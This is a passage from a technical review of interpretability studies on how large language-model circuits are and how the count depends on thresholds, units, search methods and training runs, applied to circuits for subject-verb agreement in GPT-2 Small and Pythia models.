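A check with a fixed number of neurons supports the same conclusion. Yao and colleagues measured how much a pool of 1,024 neurons adds to the effect of the main heads, and how much of that gain comes from the top 16. At training step 2,000, the top 16 supplied 12% of the gain in necessity and 18% of the gain in sufficiency. By the end, they supplied 52% and 65%.

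Circuits don't always shrink, though. In two of the pythia-410m runs, the circuits grew again during loss spikes (sudden rises in prediction error). Between step 50,000 and the end, k50 went from 12 to 30 in one run and from 35 to 255 in the other. The first run kept none of its 12 neurons and the second kept one of its 35. The second run also lost much of its ability to do agreement and had to relearn it. Yao and colleagues think training ended before its circuit could shrink again. Two of the runs without loss spikes also ended with more neurons in their circuits than they had at step 50,000.

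At the end of training, the eight runs without loss spikes had k50 values from 6 to 58, despite having the same architecture, test sentences and threshold. GPT-2 Small comes from a single training run, so a count from it might not hold for another model of the same design. This matters less when comparing two kinds of sentence in GPT-2 Small, since both counts come from the same run.

Earlier evidence suggests that a circuit can change size while the model's behaviour stays stable. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits for four tasks, including agreement, through the training of Pythia models of several sizes. According to Yao and colleagues, it found that the algorithm stayed the same during training, while the circuit's components and size could change. Tigges and colleagues counted whole heads and MLP blocks,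 so their results would not show neurons dropping out within a block.

### Bigger models and rarer words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures circuit size on a task with no grammar. The model sees five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and then the first five again, and must predict the sixth. In the corrupted version, random words replace the repeated five, so the model has nothing to match.

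The researchers used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models. They drew words from each of four frequency bands in Pythia's training text and, as a control, from all four bands according to their frequency. They ran every search three times, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

| Model | Connections in the model | Share kept by ACDC | Number kept | Threshold τ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
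| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 30.9% | about 410 | 0.00158 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 12.3% | about 1,410 | 0.00063 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 4.4% | about 3,550 | 0.00025 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 9.1% | about 910 | 0.00158 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2.8% | about 2,260 | 0.00063 | 0.50 |

The number kept is calculated from the two columns before it. The KL divergence is for the control circuit that the researchers used to choose the threshold. Pythia-1b has fewer connections than Pythia-410m because it has fewer layers and heads, though each is larger.

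Whether the circuit grows or shrinks with model size depends on whether its size is measured as a count or a percentage. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of connections it contains rises by a factor of more than five, while its share of the model's connections falls by a factor of 11.

The circuits also differ in quality. Pythia-1.4b's circuit reproduces its model's predictions less closely than Pythia-70m's does, with twice the KL divergence. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have the same number of connections, which makes their circuit sizes easier to compare, but the researchers chose a stricter threshold for Pythia-410m. The two thresholds are one step apart on the grid they tested, and moving one step changed a circuit's size by a factor of two to three. The threshold alone could therefore explain why Pythia-410m's circuit is 1.6 times as large as Pythia-1.4b's.

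Word frequency had a smaller effect. In Pythia-410m, ACDC kept 4.9% of connections for the rarest words and 4.1% for the most common ones, and in Pythia-1.4b it kept 3.2% and 2.5%. Only Pythia-70m showed the opposite pattern. The four larger models copied words with at least 92.9% accuracy in every frequency band, so the rare words weren't much harder to copy.

The researchers concluded that circuits with different connections were performing the same computation, and they called the misleading difference "phantom specialization". To test whether these models have extra machinery for rare words, they took the connections that ACDC had selected for only one condition and added them to the core that all five conditions shared. Such machinery should mainly help with rare words, but the added connections helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as the one they were selected for, depending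 on the model. In the four larger models, connections shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

In Pythia-1.4b, repeating the search with new words from the same frequency band changed the circuit almost as much as switching to a different band. Two circuits for the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Africa gives only one circuit for each setting, so his lists of heads don't show how much a second search would have changed them.

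The researchers also repeated the study on a smaller scale for agreement, using six-token prompts with an attractor. The circuits again had different connections but worked across frequency bands. This time, the circuits for rare subjects weren't systematically larger, so the effect of frequency on size may be specific to copying.

### Components that any task would need

Some components in a circuit may be there because the model needs them for almost every task. Li and Subramani looked for such components in five models, on six tasks including addition, name completion and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the top-scoring 10% of components. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the examples.

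Consistency is the share of an example's own circuit that the task's circuit covers. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, median consistency was 88.6% with EAP-IG scores and 78.4% with RelP scores. For circuits of neurons, it was only 3.9% and 4.5%, respectively. Requiring 85% of examples to share a neuron, instead of half, reduced the coverage to effectively zero. The size of a task's neuron circuit therefore depends heavily on how many examples must share a neuron for it to be included.

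They then tested whether the components matter. Since removing any large part of a model is likely to do some damage, they compared each circuit with a random set of components from outside it. The random set had the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks, which makes the comparison fairer because an MLP block is much bigger than a head. Their measure is

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

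Suppose a model's accuracy is 90%, and that it falls to 30% without the circuit and to 75% without the random set. The circuit's necessity is (75 − 30) / 90 = 0.50. Without the control, it would be (90 − 30) / 90 = 0.67. Most circuits had a clearly positive necessity, but the value was low for a Boolean logic task, even though the same components recurred across examples.

This control would be easy to apply to Africa's 12 base heads, because there are 132 others to draw from. It can't work for a circuit that contains most of a model's components, such as his circuits of 97 and 125 heads, which leave only 47 and 19 others.

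The last test was whether each circuit is specific to its task. If it is, ablating it should reduce accuracy on that task more than ablating another task's circuit does. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

| Unit | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as removing the task's own, because the circuits shared so many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. One of the other three was a head that mostly attended to the start of the text.

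The neuron circuits were usually much more specific, but ablating the one for name completion didn't affect name completion at all. Learned features, which Li and Subramani tested in Gemma-2-2B, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. No type of unit gave circuits that were both consistent across examples and specific to a task.

The scoring method matters too. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an overlap of only 0.23 for heads and blocks, and 0.16 for neurons. MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models, so counting only heads would miss nearly all of each circuit.

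None of the six tasks was agreement, and most of the shared components are MLP blocks, which Africa's circuits don't include. The heads in his circuits could therefore be more specific to agreement than these results suggest. A good test would be to ablate the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found for name completion in GPT-2 Small. If that harmed agreement as much as ablating a similar number of heads from Africa's circuits, the heads in his circuits would probably be general-purpose.

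### Two tasks in a circuit of the same size

Africa's larger circuits probably came from more varied prompts, and a circuit that covers several kinds of prompt might need more components. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the prompts come from two tasks and the circuit's size is fixed.

One pair of tasks tested in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was addition and remembering which object is in which box. Each task's circuit consisted of the top 5% of connections for that task. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on boxes, while the boxes circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. Running the search on an equal mixture of the two tasks, again keeping 5% of connections, produced a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. This circuit did at least as well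 on each task as the circuit made for that task.

The mixed circuit was largely a combination of the two single-task circuits. Of its connections, 28% were in both, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the boxes circuit, and 2% were in neither. It contained only 43% of the addition circuit's connections but did equally well on addition, so more than half of the addition circuit must have been unnecessary in this setting.

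The fixed circuit size of 5% was large enough for both mechanisms, so this experiment can't show whether a mixture of tasks needs a larger circuit than a single task. Testing that would require finding the smallest circuit that reaches a given faithfulness on each set of prompts. The experiment does show that a faithful circuit may contain more than one mechanism.

Rai and colleagues also compared variants of the same task, such as name completion with two people or three. They tested whether each variant's circuit stayed faithful on the other variant. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, this worked in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In GPT-2 Small, none of the seven pairs of name-completion variants worked in both directions.

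This seems to conflict with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where circuits from different conditions were largely interchangeable. But that study changed only the words in the prompts, while Rai and colleagues changed features such as sentence structure and the number of people. Africa's settings are more like those of Rai and colleagues. Both of the other studies got their evidence about mechanisms by testing each circuit on prompts from the other conditions, which is more informative than comparing lists of components. Africa's prefix circuit could likewise be tested on prompts without a prefix, and the no-prefix circuit on prompts with one.

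### Setting the performance before counting

Two circuits of the same size can perform very differently. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* gives faithfulness scores for circuits that contain the top 2.5% of connections in Qwen3-8B. A score of 0 matches the full model's logit difference on the corrupted prompt, and a score of 1 matches the full model's logit difference on the clean prompt. The agreement circuit scored 1.13, exceeding the full model's performance, while the arithmetic circuit scored 0.60 because it was missing a large part of its mechanism.

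Search methods can differ even more when their circuits are the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared EAP-IG with ACDC on the copying task. In models larger than Pythia-160m, ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2% to 15%.

One solution is to set the required performance first, as the Qwen3-8B study does by taking the smallest set of top-ranked connections with a faithfulness above 0.85. In that study, a fixed-size circuit for spelling out expressions such as "2 * 12 + 3" in words, without calculating them, also worked fairly well on arithmetic. The spelling circuit chosen by faithfulness worked much less well on arithmetic. The researchers think the fixed-size circuit had included extra connections that spelling didn't need.

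The same rule would remove the most obvious problem with comparing Africa's circuits, which is that they ranged from barely working to fairly accurate. The resulting count would still depend on the ranking, so a fair comparison between two kinds of sentence requires the same ranking method, unit and type of ablation for both.

The unit used to measure a circuit's size should also match what the researchers test. Some studies select individual connections but then test the circuit with every outgoing connection of the selected components intact, so the circuit they test is much larger than the one they report. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that keeping these extra connections can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

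### Measuring every size at once

Any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so another option is to measure faithfulness at many sizes and compare the curves. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that does this with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a standard set of tasks and models for comparing interpretability methods. Each method must supply circuits of nine sizes, with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model.

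MIB summarises the curve with two measures. The area under the curve is higher for circuits that do the task well, and the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1 is lower for circuits that behave more like the full model. The two measures can rank circuits differently. For example, leaving out a component that works against the right answer improves the first score, but worsens the second if faithfulness rises further above 1. For name completion in GPT-2 Small, the best score on the second measure was 0.02, compared with 0.75 for a random choice of components.

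MIB also has a common unit for circuits made of different parts. It counts connections, and a whole component counts as all of its outgoing connections. If a circuit includes only some of the dimensions of a component's output, each connection counts in proportion:

size = sum over the circuit's connections of (dimensions kept / dimensions in the sending component)

A component with 100 outgoing connections adds 100 to the circuit's size if the circuit keeps the whole component, and 25 if the circuit keeps only a quarter of its dimensions.

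Measured in this unit, most of the size of Africa's base circuit comes from its early heads. L0H4 has 145 outgoing connections if each receiving head counts once: 132 to later heads, 12 to MLP blocks and one to the output. L11H7 has only two, to the MLP block in its own layer and to the output. Of the 908 outgoing connections from all 12 heads, 792 come from the six heads in layers 0 to 2. Only 6 come from the three heads in layer 11, which include the one with the largest effect on the verb. Adding one early head could therefore increase the circuit's size more than adding dozens of late ones.

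MIB doesn't include agreement, and it compares methods on the same task rather than comparing sentence types. But it only tests a model on a task if the model's accuracy on that task is at least 75%. This rule would exclude Africa's base prompts for GPT-2 Small, which gets only 63% to 70% of them right.

### When the larger circuit becomes the smaller one

An invented example shows why the threshold matters. Suppose researchers rank GPT-2 Small's heads separately for simple sentences and for sentences with a relative clause, and get these faithfulness scores:

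| Heads in the circuit | Simple sentences | Relative clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 60 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The choice of threshold can determine whether the circuit appears to grow, stay the same size or shrink as sentences become more complex. At a threshold of 0.50, the smallest adequate circuit in the table has 5 heads for simple sentences and 10 for relative clauses. At 0.80, it has 20 heads for both. At 0.85, it has 40 heads for simple sentences and only 30 for relative clauses.

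The curves cross because the heads' contributions are distributed differently. In simple sentences, a few heads contribute most of the effect and many weak ones contribute the rest. In relative clauses, the effect is spread over about 30 heads, and the others add little. An area score would hide this difference, because the average distance from a faithfulness of 1 between 5 and 60 heads is 0.17 for simple sentences and 0.16 for relative clauses.

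Something similar happened in the training of pythia-1b, where k50 fell from 41 to 31 between step 50,000 and the end. When Yao and colleagues raised the threshold from 50% to 70%, the number of neurons rose at the end of training instead. They think this is because the final model relies more on neurons at the last position. The subject's neurons could still produce half of the effect, but reaching 70% with them alone took more of them.

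The clearest evidence of growth would be that sentences with relative clauses need more components than simple sentences at every level of faithfulness. Researchers would also need to repeat the search with new samples of each sentence type, as in the study of rare words. If two samples of simple sentences gave circuits of 20 and 35 heads, a circuit of 40 heads for relative clauses would be weak evidence of growth.
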